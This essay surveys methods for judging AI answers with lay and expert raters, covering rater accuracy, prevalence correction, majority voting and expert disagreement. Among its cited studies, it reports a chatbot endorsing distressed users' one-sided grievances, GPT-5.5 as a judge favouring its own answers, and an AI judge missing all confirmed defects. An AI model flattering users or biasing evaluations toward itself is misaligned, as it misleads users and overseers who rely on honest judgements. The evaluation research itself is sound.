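*CleanPatrick* (2025), a project on finding faults in an image collection, found a difference of this size. Crowd workers and experts agreed on 96% of the images they checked for off-topic pictures and near-duplicates, but on only 67% of those they checked for wrong labels. The experts agreed only weakly with each other on labels (a Krippendorff's alpha of about 0.42), so some of the crowd workers' disagreements with them may not have been mistakes.

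### A model test on emotional support

*What Users Cannot See* (Chi, Ganesan and colleagues, 2026) tested whether lay raters can judge answers to people in distress. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna replied to Reddit posts in which people vented or asked for advice. It answered each post three times, once without special instructions, once as a close friend and once as a licensed therapist.

The researchers looked for three behaviours in the replies: soothing the writer, reframing the situation, and endorsing the writer's framing, for example by agreeing about who is to blame or stating another person's motives as fact. Telling the writer "They clearly don't respect you" is an endorsement if the only evidence is the writer's account. Endorsement isn't always a fault, since the writer may have been wronged. But it could strengthen a mistaken grievance, and a reader who finds the reply warm may not notice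 the endorsement.

Two clinically trained annotators independently coded 60 replies for nine specific behaviours, three of each kind. The lay raters were 94 American adults from Prolific. Each read one post and its three replies, without knowing that AI had written the replies, and completed a simplified version of the same coding scheme. Each of the 90 replies in the lay study received about three lay ratings. Chi and colleagues then compared the lay majority with the two annotators wherever the annotators agreed on whether a behaviour was present.

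| Behaviour | Lay sensitivity | Lay specificity | ICC for one lay rater | Kappa between the two experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soothe | 86% | 59% | 0.29 | 0.80 |
| Reframe | 67% | 80% | 0.27 | 0.69 |
| Endorse | 60% | 86% | 0.08 | 0.40 |

The lay majority found 18 of the 30 confirmed cases of endorsement, a sensitivity of 60% (95% interval 42% to 75%). This interval is probably too narrow because the 30 cases are not independent. Each is a mark for a specific behaviour, and one reply can contribute up to three.

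The lay majority separated presence from absence about equally well for soothing, reframing and endorsement. Youden's J, which is sensitivity plus specificity minus 1, was 0.45 for soothing, 0.47 for reframing and 0.46 for endorsement, where 0 is guessing and 1 is perfect detection. The 60% therefore doesn't show that lay raters are much worse at judging endorsement than soothing. They marked soothing more readily than endorsement, which suggests that part of the problem is their threshold for marking each one. Their reluctance to mark endorsement still matters in an audit, where the missed cases are the important ones.

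Individual lay raters hardly agreed with one another on endorsement, with an ICC of only 0.08.

The experts also often disagreed with each other. Their kappa on endorsement was 0.40, which is only moderate, with an interval from 0.04 to 0.64. Counting only the cases on which both agreed excludes their disagreements, but they would sometimes have agreed by chance, so a few of the 30 cases may be doubtful. Epidemiologists face the same difficulty when every test for a disease is fallible. *A tutorial in estimating the prevalence of disease in humans and animals* covers methods for estimating how common a disease is without a perfect reference test.

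Chi and colleagues preregistered predictions that reliability would be lowest for endorsement and that people would find the friend and therapist replies about equally helpful. The results supported both. The researchers did not preregister a prediction about how many cases lay raters would detect, so the 60% is an exploratory finding that another study should check.

The friend replies endorsed the writer's framing more often than the therapist replies did, but the two scored about the same for helpfulness, at 2.87 and 2.78 on a scale from 0 to 4. A survey that asked only about helpfulness would have missed the difference in endorsement.

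### How missed faults distort a result

Suppose that lay raters with the endorsement figures, 60% sensitivity and 86% specificity, look for faults in the answers of two chatbots. The share of answers they mark as faulty will be

observed rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

The first term counts the real faults that raters find, and the second counts false alarms. If 20 of the first chatbot's 100 answers are faulty, raters find 12 of them and wrongly mark 14% of the 80 sound answers, or 11.2, for an observed rate of 23.2%. If 40 of the second chatbot's 100 answers are faulty, raters find 24 and wrongly mark 8.4 of the 60 sound answers, for an observed rate of 32.4%. The second chatbot has twice as many faulty answers, but its observed rate is only 1.4 times as high. The real gap of 20 points shrinks to 9.2 because imperfect rating multiplies it by Youden's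 J, here 0.46.

When faults are rare, false alarms outnumber correct flags, as *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) points out for automated moderation. If only 2% of a chatbot's answers are faulty, the same raters will mark about 15% as faulty, and more than nine in ten of those marks will be wrong. Readers would then learn very little about the chatbot from a headline that "the public found errors in 15% of answers".

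### Correcting the observed rate

Solving the equation for the true rate gives a formula that epidemiologists call the Rogan–Gladen estimator:

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

For the second chatbot this is (0.324 + 0.86 − 1) / 0.46, or 40%, the rate the example started with.

In practice, the sensitivity is not known exactly. If it is 75%, the top of the interval in the emotional-support study, the same observed rate corrects to 30%. If it is 42%, the bottom of the interval, the rate corrects to 66%. Reporting only "40% after correction" would therefore leave out most of the uncertainty. The comparison between the chatbots is more reliable. As long as the raters' error rates are the same for both, the second chatbot remains worse across this interval, by 15 to 33 points. Uncertainty about specificity would widen these ranges.

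Izbicki, Diniz and Bastos (2020), in *Sensitivity and specificity in prevalence studies*, criticise the usual form of the correction for treating sensitivity and specificity as known, and note that it often gives negative rates. Edwards, Zivich and colleagues (2026), in *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification*, work through an example that includes the uncertainty in both figures. In a survey of 225 pregnant women who took a rapid HIV test, 5.3% tested positive, and the correction lowers this to 2.4%. The standard error is 3.7 percentage points, so a rough 95% interval runs from below zero to almost 10%. Most of that uncertainty comes from the specificity, which an earlier study had measured on only 32 uninfected people. A test of lay raters with only 30 sound answers would have the same weakness.

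One remedy is to repeat the whole calculation many times with slightly different inputs and take the interval from the spread of the results. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), a study of AI and human reviews of scientific papers, did this 10,000 times, drawing a new sample of papers and new values for sensitivity and specificity each time.

The correction also assumes that raters make the same errors in the survey as in the test. The researchers in that study measured the error rates without any pairs of human reviews and acknowledged that applying the rates to such pairs was a plausible but untested assumption.

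The assumption is especially risky in a comparison between AI and people. Suppose raters catch 60% of the faulty answers from doctors but only 40% of those from a chatbot, whose answers are more fluent, with a specificity of 86% for both. If 30% of the doctors' answers and 35% of the chatbot's are faulty, raters will mark 27.8% of the doctors' answers and 23.1% of the chatbot's as faulty. Correcting both figures with the sensitivity measured on the doctors' answers gives 30% for the doctors and about 20% for the chatbot. The correction therefore widens the chatbot's apparent lead from about 5 to about 10 percentage points, even though its answers are faulty more often.

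Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found a real case of this reversal with AI judges. On biology questions, both judges were much better at telling right answers from wrong ones in one model's answers than in the other's. Using the same correction for both models produced a confident estimate that ranked the less accurate model higher. A reference set should therefore contain enough answers from every source in the survey to estimate the error rates separately for each source.

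No correction can help if raters mark no faults. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes an AI judge that reported no defects in a batch of conversations where human reviewers confirmed 23. Correcting an observed rate of zero with the lay raters' figures would give a fault rate of minus 30%, which is meaningless.

### When majority voting helps

A common reply is that a crowd can be right even if its members often aren't. The French mathematician Condorcet proved a version of this in 1785. His theorem assumes that each voter is more likely to be right than wrong and that voters' errors are independent of one another (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Jury Theorems*, 2021).

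Take three raters who are each right 60% of the time. The chance that all three are right is 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6, or 21.6%. The chance that exactly two are right is 3 × 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.4, or 43.2%. A majority is therefore right 64.8% of the time. For any odd number of raters n, each right with probability p, the general formula is

P(majority right) = Σ C(n, k) × p^k × (1 − p)^(n − k), summed over every k greater than n/2

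where C(n, k) is the number of ways to pick k raters out of n. With eleven raters at 60%, the majority is right about 75% of the time, and with 101 raters about 98%. But if each rater is right only 40% of the time, a majority of eleven is right about 25% of the time, and a majority of 101 about 2%. When most people fall for a fault, a bigger panel makes the wrong verdict more certain.

Raters can make the same errors without speaking to one another. The Encyclopedia entry gives shared evidence and shared ways of thinking as common causes, and lay raters of AI answers have both, since they read the same fluent paragraph and most of them lack the same piece of knowledge.

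An average accuracy of 60% can therefore come from two different kinds of answer. Suppose two thirds of the answers are easy, and each rater judges them correctly 80% of the time, while one third are misleading, and each rater judges them correctly only 20% of the time. The average is still 60%. A majority vote of eleven raters will get almost all the easy answers right and almost all the misleading ones wrong, for a total of about 66%, instead of the 75% expected if raters were 60% accurate on every answer. Adding more raters cannot raise the total above two thirds.

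*Odds Law* (2026) gives a rule for how steady a vote is when raters' votes are correlated. If the correlation between any two votes is γ, the share of n raters who vote for an answer is about as steady as it would be with n / (1 + (n − 1)γ) independent raters. At a correlation of 0.1, the share from a thousand raters is about as steady as the share from ten independent ones. The rule doesn't measure whether the vote is right. If shared causes only add noise and never make the group more likely to be wrong than right, a large enough majority will still reach the correct answer.

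A majority vote can add little accuracy when raters tend to make the same mistakes, as two studies of AI raters show. *Measuring Public Participation in Local Government* (2026) used three versions of a classifier to sort speakers at city council meetings, with accuracies of 84.7%, 85.2% and 86.7%. Their majority vote was right 87.7% of the time, one point better than the best single version, but would have been right about 94% of the time if their errors had been independent. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), nine AI judges were equivalent to 2.18 independent votes. All nine were wrong on 51 items, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. Lay people may differ from one another more than versions of a language model do, so their errors could be less closely linked, but a survey team shouldn't assume so.

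The pilot can show which situation applies if researchers check what share of raters caught each seeded fault, not only the average. If the share is near 60% for every fault, more raters will help. If it is 90% for some faults and 10% for others, more raters won't help with either group, and the researchers should find out what the missed faults have in common.

### Agreement and confidence

High agreement between raters can be measured without an expert, but it can't replace a reference set, because raters who all miss the same fault also agree. In the study by Hosking and colleagues, crowd workers passed the attention checks more than 97% of the time. Their agreement on whether an answer contained a factual error was 0.64 on a scale where 1 is perfect, which the researchers called good. In a related experiment with a similar set-up, crowd workers still reported too few factual errors.

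Lay raters can also differ consistently from experts on matters of judgement. *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (2025) compared crowd workers with trained experts on several aspects of empathy. Agreement between the two groups ranged from 0.10 to 0.63, with a median of 0.33, and the crowd workers systematically saw more empathy than the experts.

Researchers should also check whether raters' confidence predicts their accuracy. Giving more weight to raters who say they are sure helps only if those raters are right more often. This is easy to test in a pilot. After each judgement, raters say how likely they are to be right, from 50% for a guess to 100% for certainty. The researcher then groups the judgements by stated confidence and works out what percentage of each group were correct. If judgements made with 90% confidence are right 88% of the time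 and those made with 60% confidence are right 62% of the time, confidence is informative. If both groups are right about 63% of the time, the analysis should ignore it.

This check should also cover the polished faulty answers separately. Raters who base their confidence on an answer's tone may be well calibrated on plain text but confidently wrong about polished text.

### Use, narrow, train or replace

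If lay raters pass the test for every type of fault that matters to the claim, researchers can use their ratings and publish the raters' sensitivity and specificity with the result. More often, raters will pass for some types and fail for others, and the easiest response is to narrow the claim. In the emotional-support study, researchers could use lay ratings to report how helpful people found the replies, but not to claim that the replies rarely reinforced a one-sided grievance.

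Training makes sense if raters missed faults because they didn't know what to look for. Hosking and colleagues suggest precise instructions, several examples and a trained group of annotators as a partial remedy for raters who let a first impression influence every judgement. Splitting the question into parts may not be enough, since Wu and Aji found no significant improvement among crowd workers when they asked raters to judge accuracy, helpfulness and language separately. After training, raters need a second test on new items, including sound answers, because people who have just learned to look for errors may start to see them where there are none.

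When spotting a fault takes knowledge that a short training session can't supply, the remaining choice is to replace the lay raters for that part of the survey. Experts or an outside check can judge it while lay raters continue to judge clarity and appeal. AI judges are a cheaper option. In the emotional-support study, two of them agreed with the experts' average endorsement score at kappas of 0.63 and 0.65, compared with 0.41 for the lay average. However, Chi and colleagues warn that AI judges may share blind spots with the models whose answers they rate. An AI judge should therefore have to pass the same test as the lay raters, with the same reference set and pass mark.

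## Choosing experts and dealing with their disagreements

Experts hired for the parts of a survey that lay raters can't judge may not know enough about the specific question. A dermatologist, for example, may not have treated heart failure since medical school. Even specialists in the right field may disagree about which answer is better.

### Deciding who counts as an expert

A definition of expertise should name a credential, current practice and the exact subfield. To test the claim that a chatbot gives sound advice about childhood epilepsy, researchers might recruit licensed doctors who are certified in paediatric neurology and have treated children with epilepsy in the past year. A medical licence alone would admit retired surgeons. In fields without a licence, such as history, researchers can ask for a record of work instead, for example teaching or publications on the topic in the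 last five years. A degree in another subject isn't enough, so the ratings by Wu and Aji's master's graduates are closer to those of careful lay readers.

Researchers then need to check that people meet the definition. Self-reports are weak evidence when a survey pays experts more than others. Public registers of doctors, lawyers and nurses are better, as are university staff pages and replies from a work email address. A quiz is a poor substitute because applicants can use a chatbot to pass it.

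### Recruiting beyond personal contacts

Asking colleagues is the quickest way to find experts, but colleagues often share the researcher's training and opinions. A sounder method is to start from a list of everyone who qualifies, invite all of them or a random sample, and report how many took part.

In *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries*, Feng, Patel and colleagues (2026) compared three general-purpose models (Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5) with OpenEvidence, an AI tool that answers doctors' clinical questions. The main test used 620 questions that doctors in 30 specialties had put to OpenEvidence during one week in June 2026. The survey team drew doctors from a commercial database covering most licensed American doctors, looked up each one's specialty in the national register, and gave them only questions from that specialty. Each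 doctor saw two answers at a time, without knowing which system had written each, and compared them on accuracy, clinical usefulness, quality of sources, ease of checking and completeness.

OpenEvidence came first on all five. On accuracy, its share of wins was 24.7 percentage points higher than its share of losses, while GPT-5.5's share of wins was 21.1 points lower than its share of losses.

Of the 12,000 physicians invited, 149 (1.2%) completed the survey. A good list doesn't guarantee a representative panel, because the few who reply may have more time or stronger feelings about AI than those who don't. But a list does let readers see how many people declined, which they can't do when researchers recruit their friends.

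Feng and colleagues acknowledge that matching experts to questions by specialty helps most with judging accuracy and may make judgements of clinical usefulness worse. If a family doctor asks about an irregular heartbeat, a cardiologist is well placed to check the answer's accuracy, but another family doctor may know better whether it would help in a ten-minute appointment.

### Recording conflicts of interest

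OpenEvidence, one of the four competitors, sent out the survey and collected the data. The researchers had no affiliation with the company. As precautions, they chose the analysis in advance, hid the names of the systems from the statistician, and published the questions, answers and ratings. They also recorded which physicians had an OpenEvidence account, since users might recognise its style or be used to it. About half had one. OpenEvidence also led among physicians without an account, though generally by a smaller margin.

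Bias from the source of the questions is harder to remove. Developers tune a product to the questions its users ask, so a test built from those questions may favour it. Feng and colleagues discuss an earlier study in which 12 physicians rated general-purpose tools above specialised ones, including OpenEvidence, on questions from a business version of ChatGPT. In each study, the questions came from users of the kind of tool that won. The studies also differed in their raters and scoring, so the questions may not explain the opposite results. When the physicians in the newer study judged answers to questions from HealthBench, an independent set, OpenEvidence still led on accuracy, but by 14.1 points.

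A survey team should ask each expert about payments from AI companies, regular use of any product in the test, and firm public views on AI in their profession. It should also record whether the expert wrote any of the competing answers or will be an author of the paper. None of these has to disqualify an expert, but recording them lets the team check whether the result changes when it leaves those experts out.

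### Testing the panel

Experts should take the same kind of test as lay raters, since even a contracts professor can miss a misstated rule when reading quickly. The test should also repeat a few items, far enough apart that raters won't remember them, because an expert whose preference changes when an item is repeated can't be expected to agree with colleagues.

Several experts need to judge some of the same items so that the team can compare their judgments, for example by checking each expert's choices against the majority of the others. If one expert disagrees with the majority unusually often, the team should find out why before removing them, because that expert may be careless or may be the only one who knows the relevant rule.

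The reported rate of agreement depends heavily on how a team defines agreement. Feng and colleagues counted two physicians as agreeing if their ratings were within one point on a five-point scale, and report agreement of 74% to 77%. But two people picking points at random would agree 52% of the time by that definition. The weighted kappas, which correct for chance, ranged from 0.23 to 0.38 on four questions and were only 0.09 on ease of checking. Feng and colleagues call the four higher figures moderate to high, which is generous. The physicians' overall preference is still clear, because they made 1,156 comparisons.

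The researchers also used these specialist ratings to test AI judges. The three general-purpose models judged the same pairs and generally agreed with the physicians about the best system, but often disagreed about the order of the rest. GPT-5.5 favoured its own answers so strongly that its rankings correlated negatively with the physicians'.

### Sixteen contracts professors

Salinas, Frieders and colleagues (2026), in *Law Professors Prefer AI Over Peer Answers*, used a much narrower panel. They invited all 60 professors who had taught first-year contract law from a particular casebook in the previous four years. Sixteen of them, from 14 American law schools, took part. Compared with all 60, the participants were more likely to teach at a law school ranked in the top 14 (38% against 22%) and to have tenure (94% against 83%), and less likely to be women (25% against 33%).

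Each professor submitted eight questions of the kind students ask after class, and the researchers chose 40. Ten were about a case or statute, ten about a legal doctrine, ten about how the law applies to an invented situation, and ten about the reasons for a rule. In one invented situation, someone offered $10,000 to the winner of a swimming race to Alcatraz, then shouted "I revoke!" through a bullhorn when the swimmers were halfway there.

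Each professor then answered ten questions that colleagues had written. The researchers told them to spend no more than three minutes on each and avoid research if they could. Gemini 2.5 Pro answered all 40 questions, as did NotebookLM, a Google tool that could consult the casebook. Both were leading systems in August 2025, when the professors judged the answers. The researchers told both systems to write about 90 words per answer and never more than 155.

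Finally, the professors made 2,918 comparisons between two unlabelled answers. Some pairs had one answer from a professor and one from an AI system, and others had one from each of the two systems. No professor judged their own answer. For each pair, they had to choose the answer they would rather give to a student. They could also mark any answer as poor enough to harm a student's learning.

The AI systems had an average win rate of 75.33% against professors. All 16 judges preferred the AI answers overall, and even the judge least favorable to them chose them 56% of the time. The AI's lead hardly varied between the four types of question. Individual professors' win rates against the AI ranged from 3% to 51%, so the best of them roughly tied with it. On average, judges marked 3.53% of AI answers and 12.06% of professors' answers as harmful, but the rate for individual professors ranged from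 1% to almost 40%.

### Do the professors share a standard?

Legal questions often have no single right answer, so Salinas and colleagues wanted to know whether the professors were applying a common professional standard. Perhaps they shared only a general liking for AI answers, and otherwise followed their own tastes. The researchers looked at pairs of one Gemini answer and one professor's answer that at least two judges had seen. If K judges saw a pair and c of them chose Gemini, the share of judge pairs who agreed with each other is

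observed agreement = 1 − 2c(K − c) / (K(K − 1))

They compared this with what they describe as the lowest agreement consistent with Gemini's win rate:

minimum agreement = |1 − 2c/K|

Observed agreement was usually well above the minimum, and they took the excess as a sign of a shared standard.

The test can't support that conclusion, because observed agreement can never be lower than the minimum. If m of the K judges are on the less popular side, the difference is always 2m(m − 1) / (K(K − 1)), which is zero or more. If four judges split three to one on a pair, both figures are 50% and the difference is zero. If they split two to two, observed agreement is 33% and the minimum is zero, so the "sign of a shared standard" is greatest when the panel is evenly divided. Four judges tossing coins would average 50% observed agreement against a minimum of 37.5%, so they would also appear to share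 a standard.

It is fairer to compare the professors' agreement with the agreement expected by chance. If every judge independently chose Gemini 75.9% of the time, its actual win rate, two judges would agree about 63% of the time (0.759² + 0.241²). The professors agreed about 77% of the time on questions about the reasons for a rule, which suggests a shared standard. They agreed 68% of the time on cases and statutes, and 65% on doctrine and on invented situations. Because 65% is barely above chance, the professors may have shared little beyond a preference for Gemini on those last two types of question.

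Another analysis in the same paper is more informative, because it could have had the opposite result. It tested whether each judge chose the human answer more often when it was written by a professor whose answers the other judges rated highly. Judges generally did, so they agreed to some extent about which colleagues wrote good answers, although agreeing may be easy when some colleagues almost never win.

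### Was it the writing style?

Salinas and colleagues also checked whether surface style could explain the AI's lead. They used software to measure seven features of each answer: length, structure, nuance, legal references, confidence of tone, readability, and teaching devices such as questions to the student. They then used a statistical model to predict the winner of each pair from the differences in those features. Longer answers won more often, while answers with easier sentences or more teaching devices won less often.

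The AI answers won more often than the model predicted, so these seven features don't account for the whole lead. The rest could come from better legal content, from features of style that the software didn't measure, such as whether a paragraph flows or gets to the point, or both. The lengths also weren't fully matched, because the researchers based the AI's word limit on sample answers that professors had sent in with their questions, but the AI competed against a different set of answers.

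### What the professors' preference shows

The professors wrote quickly and mostly from memory, which is a reasonable imitation of answering a queue of students after class but a poor test of what they could write with an hour and a library. All the judges taught the same subject from the same book. The answers were also short, and a chatbot that writes a good 90 words on when an offer becomes irrevocable may still do badly in a long conversation with a confused student.

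The judges were almost certainly co-authors of the paper, though it doesn't say so outright. Of its 21 authors, five are at Stanford and the other 16 are at 14 law schools, which matches the number of judges and schools in the study. Three of those 16 also wrote the casebook.

The judges' co-authorship of the paper probably didn't bias the result towards AI in any simple way, since law professors have some reason to want law professors to win. But the judges knew that the study compared people with AI, and authors benefit from a surprising finding. Hiding the source of each answer reduces bias only to the extent that judges can't guess it. A second panel of contracts teachers with no part in the paper could test whether co-authorship affected the result by judging the same answers, which would take each of them a few hours.

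Even so, the study is good evidence that these professors would usually rather give a student the AI's short answer than a colleague's. Two headlines went further: Stanford Law School's *AI Outperforms Law Professors in Stanford Law Study* and ABA Journal's *Artificial intelligence is better tutor than law profs, new study finds*. No student took part, so the study doesn't show whether students learn more from the AI's answers. Julian Nyarko, who led the research, told Stanford Law School that it is still an open question how to use such tools to improve learning.

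### Three psychiatrists

All 16 professors leaned the same way. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health AI* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026), three certified psychiatrists rated AI replies to people with mental health problems and agreed with each other far less.

The researchers wrote 90 messages from imaginary users, covering problems from ADHD to suicidal thoughts, and had four models reply to each. The psychiatrists first spent 90 minutes practising with the rating scales together. They then separately scored all 360 replies on eight five-point scales, without knowing which model had written each one.

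The ICC for a single rater ranged from 0.087, for whether a reply respected the proper limits of an AI, to 0.295, for how well it showed listening. Values below 0.40 are usually considered poor. Averaging the three psychiatrists' scores raised the ICCs to only 0.223 to 0.556.

This form of the ICC falls when one rater is always stricter than another, even if both rank the replies in the same order. It also falls when the replies are much alike. On severity of harm, the psychiatrists' average scores were 4.3, 3.9 and 4.7, where 5 means no foreseeable harm. The ICC of 0.186 there mostly reflects disagreement about replies that all of them considered fairly safe, not one psychiatrist regularly seeing deadly advice where another saw none.

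Jafari and colleagues emphasise that disagreement was worst on suicide and self-harm. Scores for replies to suicidal users differed from the psychiatrists' average by 0.60 points, compared with 0.57 for self-harm and 0.46 for ADHD. The gap between suicide and ADHD is statistically significant but small on a five-point scale, and the psychiatrists disagreed just as much about replies to people with hallucinations as about replies to suicidal users. The extreme cases are more worrying, because seven of the ten most disputed replies concerned suicide or self-harm.

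### When an average is nobody's opinion

The psychiatrists disagreed most on the scale for the limits of an AI's role. One of them, rater C, gave 332 of the 360 replies a 2, including 163 of the 170 replies that rater A gave a 4. In interviews afterwards, C explained that to get a high mark, a reply had to remind the user that it came from an AI and not a professional. A was satisfied if the reply suggested professional help and didn't claim to be therapy.

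Psychiatrist A gave the reply a 4 and C gave it a 2. The average is 3, which on the study's scale describes a reply with a partial disclaimer that is still slightly too directive. A developer who trained a model to score well on the average would be aiming at a standard that neither psychiatrist holds.

Averaging works well when experts share a standard and make random mistakes. It also does little harm to a comparison of two chatbots if a strict expert is equally strict with both. It becomes misleading when experts want different things, because the average then depends on how many of each kind the researchers happened to hire. For example, most replies look acceptable with two psychiatrists like A and one like C, but most look inadequate with one like A and two like C.

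Jafari and colleagues say the three psychiatrists had different clinical philosophies. A put avoiding harm first, B cared most about whether a reply would keep someone engaged and lead them to seek help, and C stressed cultural context. The scores only partly fit that account. A high score on the two harm scales means less harm, but the researchers treat C's high scores as a sign that C saw more danger than the others. Unless C used the scales backwards, C was the least worried about harm, though the strictest about limits and empathy.

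### What three raters can show

Jafari and colleagues found that three qualified psychiatrists disagreed badly after joint training. They rightly call this result an existence proof, since three raters are enough to show that such disagreement can happen. The result is also reason enough for an AI company not to rely on one psychiatrist's scores.

Three raters are too few to show how common each view is among psychiatrists. Each philosophy in the study had one representative, so we can't separate the effect of the philosophy from that of the person. C may be typical of psychiatrists who stress culture, or may just be strict about disclaimers. Each psychiatrist also rated each reply only once, so we don't know how often they would have rated the same reply differently a second time.

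Stanford's *Study exposes major flaw in AI mental health safety testing* reports that more than 100 psychiatrists polled at a conference were almost evenly split on safety, empathy and correctness. This suggests that the original three weren't unusual, but the poll was informal, the respondents were attending a talk on expert disagreement, and the article gives no figures for the split. In the same article, Jafari says that it makes no difference whether there are 3, 10 or 1,000 experts if they don't agree. That is true if the aim is a single correct score, but learning how many psychiatrists would insist on a disclaimer requires a larger panel.

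### Options when experts disagree

Experts should rate alone first, then read one another's reasons and rate again, and the researchers should publish both sets of ratings. As with lay raters, a score that changes after someone explains an objection was probably a mistake, and one that doesn't change probably reflects a different standard. Jafari and colleagues argue that discussion can't resolve the kind of disagreement they found, but they didn't test this. Their psychiatrists practised together beforehand but did not go back over the disputed replies. They also argue that long discussions may produce conformity instead of independent judgement, which is a real risk, especially if a junior doctor has to contradict a senior one.

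The scale on which A and C disagreed combined several criteria. A 2 meant that the AI gave no disclaimer and strayed into diagnosis or treatment, while a 4 meant that it stated its role clearly and recommended professional care where needed. A reply in which the AI recommends a therapist but never says it is an AI fits half of each description. It would be better to ask separately whether the AI identifies itself as one, whether it recommends professional help, and whether it gives a diagnosis. A and C would probably agree on nearly all of these. They would still disagree about whether a disclaimer is necessary, but that disagreement would be visible and confined to one question.

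**Reporting the split.** "Two of three psychiatrists found the reply acceptable, and one objected that it had no disclaimer" is more useful than "3.3 out of 5". For a larger study, Jafari and colleagues suggest asking experts to state their clinical approach before they start, so that researchers can report results for each approach. They also suggest treating strong disagreement as a signal that a reply needs human review. Some results don't depend on which panel member's standard is right, such as the finding that all 16 law professors preferred the AI answers overall.

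If a product needs a single standard, someone has to choose it. A crisis line might reasonably give more weight to psychiatrists who prioritize avoiding harm. The developer should then say whose standard it adopted and why, since readers can't learn this from an average of the experts' ratings.

Some disagreements about which answer is better are disagreements about what effect it will have, and researchers can test these by measuring the outcome. Salinas and colleagues recommend randomised trials in real courses, in which some students get AI support and researchers compare what the students learn. Such a trial could show that the answers professors like best are not the ones students learn most from. In mental health, researchers could record whether people contacted a doctor or felt better a month later.

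Outcomes are slower and more expensive to collect than opinions, and the most important ones can be too rare to measure. For example, a trial would need a huge number of participants to detect a difference in suicides. Experts can also have the same disagreement again when choosing an outcome. If users of one chatbot come back every day, a psychiatrist like B might see that as a sign of engagement, while another might see it as dependence.

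## Helping lay raters judge answers beyond their knowledge

When lay raters fail the pilot test and experts are too scarce to judge every answer, researchers can give the lay raters help, such as a pharmacist's notes. Help is appropriate if the survey asks whether an answer meets the standards of a field, because the goal is accurate verdicts. It spoils the result if the survey asks whether people like or believe the answer, because ordinary readers won't have that help. A survey that needs both kinds of verdict should ask about liking and belief before giving raters the help.

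### Reference answers and checklists

The cheapest aid is a reference answer, which an expert writes once for each question and raters can use with every chatbot's reply. Raters then don't need to know the right dose of a drug, for example, because they can check whether the reply gives the same dose as the reference. But if the reference recommends one blood-pressure drug and the chatbot recommends another that is equally suitable, a lay rater will probably mark the reply down. Raters also can't use the reference to check a claim that it doesn't mention.

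A checklist takes more of the experts' time, because they have to decide which points matter and turn each into a question that a lay person can answer, such as "Does the answer warn against taking ibuprofen with warfarin?" rather than "Is the advice safe?" Checklists are especially useful for catching omissions, which lay readers rarely notice unaided. But they cover only the faults somebody foresaw, so an answer can satisfy every item and still contain an invented side effect. Adding a final question about whether the answer makes any other medical claims lets raters refer such answers to an expert.

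Having a language model write the list of checking questions did not improve accuracy in one study. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, gave 106 freelancers 48 two-choice questions about contract law, evidence law, surgery and Lojban, an invented language. The freelancers read GPT-4's answer to each question, knowing that it was usually right, and then spent about 20 minutes researching online. Half of them also received questions, written by GPT-4, to guide their checking. Those who received the checking questions got 73% right, and the others got 74%. Specialists thought only about 40% of the checking questions were likely to help, so a list written by experts might have done better.

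### Web search

A rater with a search engine can confirm that a court case exists or look up the usual dose of a drug, but recognising which facts matter takes training. The best-known evidence comes from GPQA (2023), a set of 448 multiple-choice questions that specialists in biology, physics and chemistry wrote to be "Google-proof". According to the summary in *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026), highly skilled non-experts answered 34% correctly, after spending an average of more than 30 minutes per question with unrestricted web access. Guessing would have scored 25%. People who held or were studying for a doctorate in the right field scored 65%, or 74% after adjusting for mistakes found later.

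GPQA is close to a worst case because its writers tried to write questions that people couldn't answer by searching the web. A popular subset, GPQA Diamond, is more extreme because it keeps only questions that most non-experts got wrong. This selection guarantees a low non-expert score, so the score is not new evidence about people.

Searching worked better on the questions Recchia and colleagues used. Ten people who had web access but never saw GPT-4's answers got 73% right, about the same as people who did see them. The ten scored between 50% and 90%, and the best two beat all 106 participants in the main experiment. Ten people are too few to prove much, but the spread suggests that a team may gain more by finding good researchers than by improving the aid.

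In the main experiment, people also became more confident in GPT-4's answer after researching it, even when it was wrong and even when they earned $15 for each correct answer. Recchia and colleagues suspect that people who found support for any part of the answer became surer of its conclusion. Raters could guard against this by researching the question before they read the answer. Web access also makes it easier to consult a chatbot without permission, which the survey team has to watch for.

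Another option is to find the evidence for lay raters. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, a Google DeepMind study, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) asked people on Prolific whether single sentences from Gemini's replies were accurate. On 280 sentences that an AI fact-checker was unsure about, unaided raters were right 69.3% of the time, compared with 73.3% for raters who saw the fact-checker's search results and the quotations it had picked out, but not its verdict. Showing raters the search results alone made no significant difference.

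### Written justifications

Chatbots usually explain their answers, which gives raters steps to check, but a model can also write a coherent explanation for a wrong answer.

Zhu, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *Justified or Just Convincing?*, call the useful property "error verifiability". It is the degree to which a justification enables a rater to tell whether an answer is correct. To measure it, they first have raters judge answers without any justification, which sorts the answers into four groups: wrong answers that raters accepted, wrong answers they caught, right answers they doubted and right answers they accepted. Then raters see the justifications, and the score is

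error verifiability = (v₁ + v₂ + v₃ + v₄) / 4

where each v is the share of correct verdicts in one of the four groups once raters have the justification. The equal weights stop blind trust from scoring well. If a chatbot is right 90% of the time, a rater who accepts everything will be right 90% of the time too, but will score only 0.5 on this measure.

In the human part of the study, 19 undergraduates judged AI answers to competition-level maths problems without a calculator or scratch paper. Each saw eight answers alone and eight with the AI's working. They were right 83.6% of the time without the working and 80.9% with it. This difference of about four judgements in 150 could easily be chance, but there is no sign that the working helped.

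These students had passed a test of spotting errors in AI solutions and could probably do much of the maths themselves, so they weren't typical lay raters. Three AI raters that had to answer without working through the problem improved from 55% to about 85% when they saw the justification. Zhu and colleagues conclude that justifications help most when they supply something the rater lacks. It is still unclear whether people who can't do the maths, the group a survey most needs to help, would gain in the same way or would simply find the working convincing.

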